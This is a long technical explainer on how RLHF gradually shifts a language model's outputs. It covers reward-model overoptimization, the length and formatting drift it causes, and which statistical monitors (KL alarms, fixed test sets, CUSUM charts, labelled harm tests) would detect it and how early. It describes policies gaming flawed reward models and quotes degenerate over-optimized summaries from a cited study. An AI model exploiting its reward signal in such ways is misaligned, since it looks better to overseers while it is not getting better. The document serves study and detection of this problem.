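# Gradual drift of model outputs during training on human feedback, and which tests would have caught it

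## How training on human feedback changes a model's outputs step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers in pairs, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. A long series of small updates then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with revisions up to September 2026) describes RLHF as one stage in a longer sequence that now also includes training on problems with checkable answers.

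Each update changes the model very little, but over a whole run the changes can add up to answers that are much longer, full of bulleted lists, or quick to agree with the user. This gradual change in the distribution of a model's responses is called output drift. Developers want some of it, since changing a model's manner is a large part of the training's purpose. Other drift comes from flaws in the learned score, which then rises while the answers get no better or get worse. How the drift arises determines whether a test could tell the two kinds apart, and how early in training.

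### The pipeline and its objective

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that most later work follows. The researchers began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could continue a text but did not reliably follow instructions, and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank responses. Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts trained GPT-3 to imitate the example answers, producing the starting model for reinforcement learning. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs within each ranking. During reinforcement learning, which used about 31,000 prompts, the model produced responses, the reward model scored them, and updates made high-scoring responses more likely. The model being updated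 is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response.

The reward model rests on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 0.1 higher, 52.5%. Training picks the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, the reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, while two raters agreed 72.6% of the time. This is about as accurate as one could expect on the kind of responses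 the raters had seen, most of which came from supervised models.

Reinforcement learning then maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use one in 2026.

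Three algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each response's reward with the reward predicted by an auxiliary network, and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the auxiliary network and compares each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to optimize the same objective.

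### Why a slight preference keeps the outputs moving

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally correct, one long and one short. The starting model gives each half the time. Raters choose the long one 52.5% of the time, and the reward model has learned this preference exactly, so it scores the long response 0.1 higher.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they total one. The odds between two responses therefore shift by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) adopted a default setting of β = 0.05 for their own runs in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At that setting, the reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds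 by exp(2), or about 7.4. The best policy under this objective then gives the long response 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 52.5% of the time. This happens even with the penalty applied and a reward model that represents the raters' preferences accurately.

Training approaches that end point gradually. In a simple idealisation, each update multiplies the odds by the exponential of a step size times the gap that remains once the penalty is subtracted. With a step size of 0.5, the long response's share of the outputs goes like this:

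| Updates | Share of long responses, no penalty | Share of long responses, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| 40 | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| 80 | 98.2% | 85.0% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87.9% |

Each update changes the policy only slightly, but the changes accumulate because the reward gap is the same every time and each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

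Real responses come in every length, so the ceiling no longer applies. Suppose lengths follow a bell curve around 200 tokens (word fragments) with a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model adds 0.001 per token. Without a penalty, the same kind of update raises the average by 1.25 tokens. The spread stays the same, so the next update adds another 1.25, and after 100 updates the average is 325. The KL divergence here grows with the square of the number of updates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports roughly the same growth in real training without a penalty. With the penalty at β = 0.05, the average would settle at 250.

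Such drift is easy to miss when comparing neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). In a batch of 64 responses, chance alone moves the average length by about 6 tokens, five times the effect of one update. After twenty updates, the average is 25 tokens above the starting model's, and a comparison with the starting model would show the drift clearly.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the same multiplicative dynamics, in which the ratio between the probabilities of a better-scoring and a worse-scoring response grows exponentially, but warns that they simplify what ordinary gradient updates do. A real reward model may also stop adding reward beyond some length. Even so, training can make poor responses more likely. *RLP* (2025) gives an example of four sampled chains of reasoning, all with negative reward, in which the above-average ones still gain probability. A surface feature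 can therefore be reinforced if responses with it score only slightly better than responses without it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer responses in the preference data.

DPO also leads to overoptimization, even though it trains no reward model that could be exploited. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that when win rates judged by GPT-4 are plotted against distance from the starting model, DPO and related methods follow the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not remove the overoptimization.

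### Three events that can fall at different steps

At some point in a run, the outputs leave the region where anyone checked the reward model. At some point their quality stops improving, and perhaps at some point an alarm goes off. These are separate events, which is the main reason it is hard to judge a test.

Training moves the policy outside the checked region almost at once. Ackermann and colleagues argue formally that if the reward model cannot match human preferences perfectly everywhere, the version that best fits the starting model's responses is generally no longer the best fit after the first policy update. Collecting more labels on the starting model's responses does not remove this mismatch. The argument does not establish how large the mismatch is at any given step, and it may be trivial early on.

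Experiments with periodically retraining the reward model suggest that leaving it fixed hurts performance as the policy changes. Each retraining gave extra weight to the labelled responses that the current policy was more likely to produce. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. However, much of the gain may come from another part of the method, which resets the penalty to measure distance from a recent policy instead of the starting model. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method.

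Quality can keep improving long after the policy has left its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, first rose and then fell as the policy moved away. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the preference data limits how far the policy can usefully move. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore adds only about 2.3 units of useful KL divergence. The law fitted their data closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons, but they tested it by selecting among or reweighting responses from a fixed model. Gao and colleagues had found that step-by-step reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement,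 so the 2.3 figure does not apply directly to a PPO run.

Outputs also keep changing after quality stops improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failures in this kind of training, describes a typical pattern in which the median response length keeps rising while correctness stays flat, usually between steps 100 and 200.

When an alarm goes off depends on what the detector measures and on its threshold. An alarm on KL divergence with a low threshold goes off while the policy is still learning something useful, and one with a high threshold may go off after quality has fallen. Gao and colleagues also point out that a policy can change in ways that raise the divergence without affecting the proxy reward or the gold reward, and that a very small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising the divergence.

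Some drift is harmless. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable properties of text, through a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The features that grew in step with the reward were mostly paragraph breaks, line breaks, markdown formatting and the markers between steps of reasoning. Two of the step markers correlated with the reward at 0.92 and 0.84. A formatting monitor would have detected a strong, steady trend, but the trend mainly reflected answers becoming easier for the grader to extract. Length is an ambiguous case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) criticise how much RLHF relies on length, but grant that a longer answer may simply be more informative. A monitor can therefore detect a change, but somebody has to judge the new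 responses to determine whether it is harmful.

### Fixed test sets and a moving policy

The usual way to check a reward model is to score it on comparisons it has not seen. A stricter check uses a fixed shifted test set, which is assembled once and deliberately differs from the training data, for example by including harder prompts or unfamiliar subjects or formats. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that many reward models lose accuracy under these shifts. They also warn that accuracy on a test set may not predict how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning.

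In a standard run, the reward model does not change after its own training ends, so its accuracy on a fixed test set is the same at the first checkpoint and the last. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that developers monitor, among other things, KL divergence and accuracy on held-out preferences. With a frozen reward model and a fixed test set, only KL divergence can change during the run. The test set can reveal a weakness in the reward model before the policy's training starts, but it cannot show when the policy reaches that weakness.

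The other reason is that the policy may move in a direction the test set doesn't cover. The makers of a test set choose its displacements in advance, from what they can think of, whereas the policy moves in whatever direction raises the reward. That direction depends on quirks of the preference data that nobody may have noticed. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the reward model has to extrapolate on styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the labelled data. Developers can also change the direction when they intervene. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for one feature, such as length, redirects the pressure towards other features that the reward model also favours. A test set with pairs of padded and concise answers would catch the length example above before the first update, earlier than any detector that runs during training, but it would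 not detect a preference for bold text.

The alternative is to test on the policy's current outputs. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Ackermann and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on pairs drawn from the current policy. The accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward improved at first and then worsened. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a separate term for the mismatch between the preference data and the policy's outputs in a bound on the error of the whole procedure, and notes that collecting preference data closer to the policy's own distribution can reduce it. Testing on current outputs is expensive because people or a better reward model must judge the new responses. Detectors that track only length, word frequencies or divergence need no labels, so they can show that the outputs have changed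 but not whether the change is bad.

A test applied to a documented training run can receive one of four verdicts. The drift was *flagged early* if the test crossed its threshold at or before the onset of exploitation, which is the training step at which the reward begins, by a stated criterion, to rise because the model is exploiting a flaw in the score. If nobody established an onset, the step at which measured quality peaked can be used instead. The drift was *flagged late* if the test crossed its threshold after that step, and *not flagged* if the test covered the run and never crossed its threshold. Otherwise, the verdict is *cannot be told from published data*. This verdict applies when a study reports only a starting value and a final value, because two values don't show the order of events or whether the change was gradual. It often applies when nobody ran the test, although the result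 can sometimes be reconstructed from published curves, which is weaker evidence than a recorded alarm.

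## Tests for changed data before they reached language models, 1954 to 2021

Statisticians have long studied how to detect changes in a stream of data. An outlier score evaluates one item at a time, a two-sample test compares two batches, and a sequential chart adds up small deviations as they arrive. Researchers developed these methods for factory output, photographs and news text, but a developer could run any of them on a policy's responses without human judgments. The methods differ greatly in how soon they would detect a change that grows a little with every update.

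### Judging one item at a time

Image classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into a probability for each class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities to detect outliers. If it is low, the item may not resemble the training data. The probabilities are misleading if taken literally. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The method can still work because it only requires familiar items to score higher than unfamiliar ones, which they tended to do.

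The ordering is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar item scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and it separated these from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. A classifier trained on film reviews did equally well against product reviews. For a program that labels parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, the AUROC was 80% against tweets but only 61% against weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper writing. The weblog test most resembles output drift, because the new text differs from the old mainly in style.

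The softmax uses only the very end of the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took their measurement further inside. Their score for an item x starts from f(x), the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes for it:

M(x) = max over classes c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

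Here μ_c is the average list for the training items of class c. Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary within a class and which ones vary together. Without its minus sign, the expression in brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. For a single number, it reduces to the square of (value − average) / standard deviation. If an item is 2 units from the average in a direction where training items have a standard deviation of 4, its squared distance is 0.25. If the standard deviation is 0.5, its squared distance is 16. The maximum comes from the nearest class, so a very low score means the item is far from every class.

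Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, as the foreign data. They set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed. At that setting, the softmax baseline caught 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score caught 55%. A version that combined scores from several layers and slightly adjusted each image before scoring it caught 96%.

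That last figure depended on advance knowledge, because the researchers had tuned the detector on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets, including the house numbers. When they tuned it instead on familiar images altered to fool the network, it caught 76% of the house numbers. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same change cut detection of house numbers from 92% to 42%. A developer watching for drift can't tune a detector on the responses that the policy will drift towards, because nobody has a sample of them in advance.

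### One image dataset against another

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate it. Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used well-known datasets, treating one as familiar data and another as foreign. This made evaluation easy and repeatable, and pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN became standard tests.

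A generative model learns how probable each possible image is, and researchers had suggested since the 1990s that images with low probability under such a model must be novel. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this test can fail even when the new images look nothing like the training images to a person. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where a lower figure means a more probable image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained models didn't help. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the gap was there throughout.

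The researchers' explanation is that house-number images (SVHN) have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, near the middle, where the model's probability density is high. To check this, they made images greyer, which reduces their variation, and the likelihood rose. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

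Something similar could happen with text. If a policy drifts towards bland, repetitive answers, the starting model may well assign those answers a higher probability than it assigns to its own typical output, and an alarm triggered by low probability would not go off. The KL divergence avoids this problem because its true value is never negative, whichever way the policy moves.

Dataset pairs are a poor guide to slow drift, even when a detector separates them well. The change from animals to house numbers is abrupt and affects every foreign image completely. During RLHF, the policy's responses after fifty updates overlap almost entirely with the starting model's, and most would look ordinary on their own. An AUROC of 98% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN measures how well a score separates two fixed collections, not how long the detector would take to react while one slowly turned into the other.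 The 61% on weblogs is probably a better guide to how a single-item score would perform early in a run.

### Comparing batches

A change too small to see in one item may be detectable across a thousand. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested this systematically on images. Their procedure reduces each image to a short list of numbers, then tests whether the lists from two batches could have come from the same distribution. One of their tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the batches on one number at a time. For every value, it calculates the share of each batch that lies below that value, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. With K numbers there are K tests, so the researchers set the significance threshold for each at 5%/K, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

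The best short list of numbers for comparing two batches of images was the softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier built for another purpose. Surprisingly, testing each number separately did about as well as more elaborate tests on all of them jointly. Training a new classifier to tell the two batches apart, a popular alternative, worked badly with 100 images or fewer and improved with more.

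With the best method, the share of shifts detected depended heavily on how strong the shift was and on how many new images the test had:

| Strength of shift | 20 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 18% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 42% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 83% | 96% | 100% |

The small shifts included faint noise and slight rotations. The percentages are rough because they average over several types of shift, with only five random splits of the data for each, but the pattern is clear. Shifts that affected only some of the images were also harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the test detected 84% of shifts that changed every image and 54% of those that changed one in ten.

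Output drift begins as a small shift, which puts it in the row of the table with the worst results. But reinforcement learning already generates new responses at every update, so a test that needs no labels can use all of them without extra sampling.

A test with enough data will also detect differences that do not matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that the official training and test portions of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, differ from each other. The sixes in the training portion lean slightly to the right. The probability of such a large difference by chance was about 3 in 10 billion, but the difference did not harm the classifier. In another experiment, their test correctly detected that a batch showed objects from new angles, and again the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The researchers left for later work both language and data that arrive over time,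 where neighbouring measurements are correlated. A test for monitoring a policy must handle both.

### Adding up small deviations

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces change detection to quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Factories of that period used charts, named after Walter Shewhart, that raise an alarm when a single measurement lies more than three standard deviations from its target. These charts work well when a machine breaks, but they can miss slow wear for a long time. Each measurement may stay inside the limits, and because the chart tests each one separately, it raises no alarm even if the last twenty were all slightly high.

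In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which does make use of it. For upward changes it keeps one running number:

C_n = max(0, C_{n−1} + Z_n − k), with C_0 = 0

Z_n is the number of standard deviations by which the latest measurement exceeds the normal average. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted at each step, and the chart raises an alarm when the running sum C_n exceeds a threshold h. While nothing has changed, Z_n averages zero, so subtracting k keeps pulling the sum down, and taking the maximum with zero stops it from becoming negative. If the average of Z_n rises above k, the sum keeps climbing. Each step needs only the previous sum and the new measurement.

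In lecture notes on *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) works through a case with ten normal samples followed by ten whose average has risen by 0.45 standard errors. The three-sigma chart never gives an alarm, but a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 5.597 gives one at the third sample after the change. The alarm came that early partly by luck, because those three samples averaged 2.0 standard errors above normal.

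JMP, a maker of statistics software, lists average waiting times for a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. After a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes 38 samples on average to raise an alarm, while the older three-sigma chart takes 155. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms when nothing has changed, averaging one every 465 samples compared with one every 370. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2 samples on average compared with 2.6.

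The user of a CUSUM chart must choose in advance what size of shift to detect. The best allowance is half the expected shift. Bourazas notes that with this setting, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift of that size faster on average. A poor choice greatly reduces the chart's power, according to *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021). The optimality result also assumes a sudden, lasting shift. Drift has no single size, although Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts and trends as the chart's main use.

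Correlated measurements are a more serious problem when applying a CUSUM to a training run. The published false-alarm rates assume that each measurement is independent of the last. In one of Bourazas's examples, a chart designed for one false alarm in 200 samples gives one in 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next measurement. Batches from a training run could be correlated in this way if, for instance, similar prompts come up together. The standard remedy is to model the correlation using data from a period without change, then chart only that model's prediction errors.

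### An invented run with five alarm rules

The following training run is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Response lengths start with an average of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The average grows by 1 token every 10 updates, and the standard deviation stays the same. Every 10 updates, the developer samples 256 responses and measures their average length, which has a standard error of 60/√256 = 3.75 tokens. The developer knows the starting model's average precisely, from a much larger sample.

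If the alarm goes off when a batch's average is three standard errors (11.25 tokens) above the starting model's, the drift reaches that threshold near update 113.

A CUSUM on the same batches, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, detects the drift sooner. Each check adds another 0.27 standard errors to the expected deviation, so the sums after the first eight checks are 0, 0.03, 0.33, 0.90, 1.73, 2.83, 4.20 and 5.83. The sum passes 5 at update 80, when the average response is only 8 tokens longer than at the start. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms. Without any drift, it would give one about once in 930 checks, compared with about once in 740 for the three-standard-error rule.

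If the developer instead compares each batch with the previous one, the expected difference is always 1 token, however far the responses have drifted in total. The standard error of a difference between two batches is 5.3 tokens, so the expected difference is only 0.19 standard errors. The three-standard-error rule would raise an alarm about once in 400 comparisons. Roughly six runs in seven would reach update 600 without an alarm, with responses 60% longer than at the start.

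An outlier score on single responses does little better. If lengths follow a bell curve, only 1% of the starting model's responses are longer than about 240 tokens. A cut-off at that length flags 1.6% of responses at update 113, or about four in a batch of 256 instead of two or three, and about 9% at update 600. The AUROC, which is the measure Hendrycks and Gimpel used, is 55% for telling responses at update 113 from the starting model's by length. That is barely better than guessing, although the batch average is already three standard errors from normal. The flags become more useful if the developer counts them in each batch. The expected count passes three standard errors above normal near update 255.

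| Alarm rule | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 5 | Starting model | Alarm near update 80 |
| Batch average, three standard errors | Starting model | Alarm near update 113 |
| Number of responses over the 1% cut-off, three standard errors | Starting model | Alarm near update 255 |
| Batch average, three standard errors | Previous batch | Almost never |
| Single response over the 1% cut-off | Starting model | Flags 1.6% of responses at update 113, about 9% at update 600 |

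These are the points where the expected values cross the threshold. In a real run, chance would make the alarms come earlier or later. By update 80, the three-standard-error rule would already have raised an alarm in about four runs in ten, and the CUSUM in more than six in ten.

Every rule in the table uses only the length of the responses. The alarm comes anywhere from update 80 to practically never, depending on what the developer compares the responses with and how many of them the rule pools. A better score could hardly make up for a bad reference. For the comparison of neighbouring batches to reach three standard errors, the score would have to separate them sixteen times as sharply as length does. Even a good reference is much less useful if it is poorly measured. If the developer had estimated the starting average from only 256 responses, the three-standard-error alarm would come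 at about update 159 instead of update 113. The score also has to measure something that the drift affects. None of these rules would detect bold text spreading through answers of constant length.

### Whether the change does harm

All five rules would give the same results if the longer answers were better, because no test without labels can distinguish padding from useful detail.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a test that raises an alarm only for changes that make a model's results worse. The user picks a measure of loss, such as the share of wrong answers, and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. The method calculates an upper limit on the model's original error rate from labelled examples of the original data. It updates a lower limit on the current error rate as new labelled examples arrive.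 The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

The lower limit has to hold throughout the monitoring. An ordinary confidence limit is valid for only one look at the data, so checking again after each new example raises the chance of an error. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas set an ordinary limit and their own to fail 10% of the time. Under continuous monitoring, the ordinary limit soon exceeded that rate, while theirs did not. A developer who applies a one-off significance test at every checkpoint has the same problem.

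Their experiments show why harm needs its own test. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then fed it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. Only shifting consistently raised the error rate above the tolerance, though it arguably looks the least damaging of the three to a person. When they added fog to photographs, only the heaviest of three levels consistently did harm. A test for *any* change could have raised an alarm in all of these cases, and a person judging the digits by eye would have misjudged which alteration was most harmful.

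The method also allows for gradual change by tracking the average error over all the new examples so far. In a simulated drift, where the mix of classes changed in steps every 200 examples, it consistently detected the harm. But the average lags behind the current error rate. If the error rate rises in a straight line, the average rises only half as much, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the current rate gets at least 10 points worse before any alarm. The size of the harm also affects how quickly it is detected. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the loss has increased.

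All of this requires labels. In image classification a label is the correct class, which may become available later at little cost. In RLHF it would be a new judgement of each response, which is expensive. Suppose the longer answers in the invented run had begun to lose to the starting model's answers, winning 45% of comparisons instead of 50%. For that gap to equal three standard errors, the developer would need about 900 judged pairs for a single test, and more for continuous monitoring. Rabanser and colleagues suggest reducing the number of labels by training a classifier to tell new data from old, then labelling only the examples it most confidently classifies as new. In their experiments this gave a good approximation of the accuracy on the new data with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels. For a policy, those examples would be the responses least like the starting model's, so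 they are a sensible place to begin reading, though not a fair sample of everything the policy writes.

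## The first measurements of rising reward and falling quality, 2020 to 2022

Researchers need a second measure of quality, one that the training does not optimize, to find the point where a rising reward stops meaning better answers. Human judges are the obvious but expensive choice. Four studies between 2020 and 2022 each used a different measure. One paid human judges, one trained a second reward model on separate data, one used a large reward model in place of people, and one used simulated worlds whose true objective the researchers had written themselves.

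### Summaries that improved and then got worse

The first measurements used human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

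The researchers then tested how far they could optimize against the reward model. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of it, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had their labelers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference for the policies' summaries fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

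Each point on that curve is a separately trained policy, not a checkpoint from one run, so the curve shows how quality varied with the amount of optimization but not the training step at which quality peaked.

The worst summaries, from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250, are easy to recognise. A post about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by a plea for help. The paper includes eight of them, on subjects from gymnastics to unemployment. All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", some spelling of the non-word "thoghtwise", and "pls". They still give the gist of the posts.

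A count of words that the starting model rarely writes would surely have flagged this policy. The published data don't show whether it would have done so before quality peaked, because the paper prints no over-optimized samples from the policies in between.

Stiennon and colleagues also scored their reward models on several fixed test sets. In one, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave the altered summary the higher score in 66% of pairs. The larger one, with 6.7 billion, did so in only 25%. But the larger model was worse on another test, which compared a post's title repeated twice with the title alone. It scored the repeated title higher in 42% of pairs, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

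The smaller model's tendency to favor requests may help explain the over-optimized policy's pleas for help, since that policy had trained against a reward model of the same size. The paper does not make this connection, and the policy had trained against an earlier version, which may not have had the same tendency. If it did, the fixed test could have revealed part of the problem before the first update, although no test would have included "thoghtwise".

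The study also found that the larger reward model agreed with the labelers on 70% of pairs of outputs from a supervised model, but on 62% of pairs from a policy trained with human feedback. The labelers' agreement with one another fell too, from 71% to 60%, with an uncertainty of about 6 points on the second figure, so the pairs had probably become harder to judge. A developer who monitors accuracy on current outputs therefore needs two people to judge some of the same pairs. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy that occurs only because the policy has improved could be mistaken for a problem with the reward model.

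### Two reward models from one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes having people compare snapshots of the policy as the rigorous test, but a slow and expensive one. The paper's cheaper substitute is adapted from the ordinary machine learning practice of holding back part of the data to see whether a model has merely memorised the rest.

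The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained a policy against a reward model from one half and scored its responses throughout the run with reward models from the other half, which had no influence on the training. They repeated this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using held-out reward models of the same seven sizes.

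The two scores agreed closely at first in every case. In the runs that the paper highlights, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the reward model used for training began to give a higher average score than the held-out one. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. This was the first of the four studies to track a second measure of quality through individual training runs of a language model, so it comes closest to showing a test detecting the drift during training.

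The gap between the scores can grow without the responses getting worse. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the training score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both following bell curves. Choosing responses by that score favors both high quality and high noise. If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so the gap grows for as long as training continues, but quality never falls.

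This test can also miss real drift. Bai and colleagues warn that their experiments are not conclusive because the two sets of reward models may fail in the same way. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so if most of them liked confident answers, both reward models would learn to reward confidence and no gap would open between their scores. The runs also limited responses to 32 tokens, so they could not have shown the growth in length that later became the most familiar form of drift.

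In a separate run with a limit of 128 tokens, crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy. Their preference for the policy rose substantially during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. A large part of the difference arose because the prediction used a policy's single reply at the end of an existing conversation, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the policies from the start. Attributing the whole difference to exploitation of the reward model would therefore overestimate the exploitation.

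Another of their plots compares the policy's scores during training with the range of scores in the labelled data, which could serve as a check that needs no new labels. One policy's helpfulness scores stayed inside that range, but its harmlessness scores moved to the extreme upper end, where there was little data. The researchers blamed such over-optimization for early assistants recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

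Their remedy was to collect new comparisons of the latest policies' responses about once a week and retrain. In a controlled experiment with about 44,000 comparisons for each reward model, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on these newer responses.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues wanted measurements at many more points than human judges could supply. So they treated the scores of the six-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT project as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized against the proxies while recording the gold score.

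They plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and tried two ways of optimizing. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO. These formulas fitted the gold score, relative to the starting model's:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

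α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before confirming it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated reasonably well, but it cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

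The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The peak for reinforcement learning takes one more step. Multiplying out gives R = αd − βd log d, and its slope is

α − β log d − β

At the peak the slope is zero, so log d = α/β − 1, and therefore

d = exp(α/β − 1)

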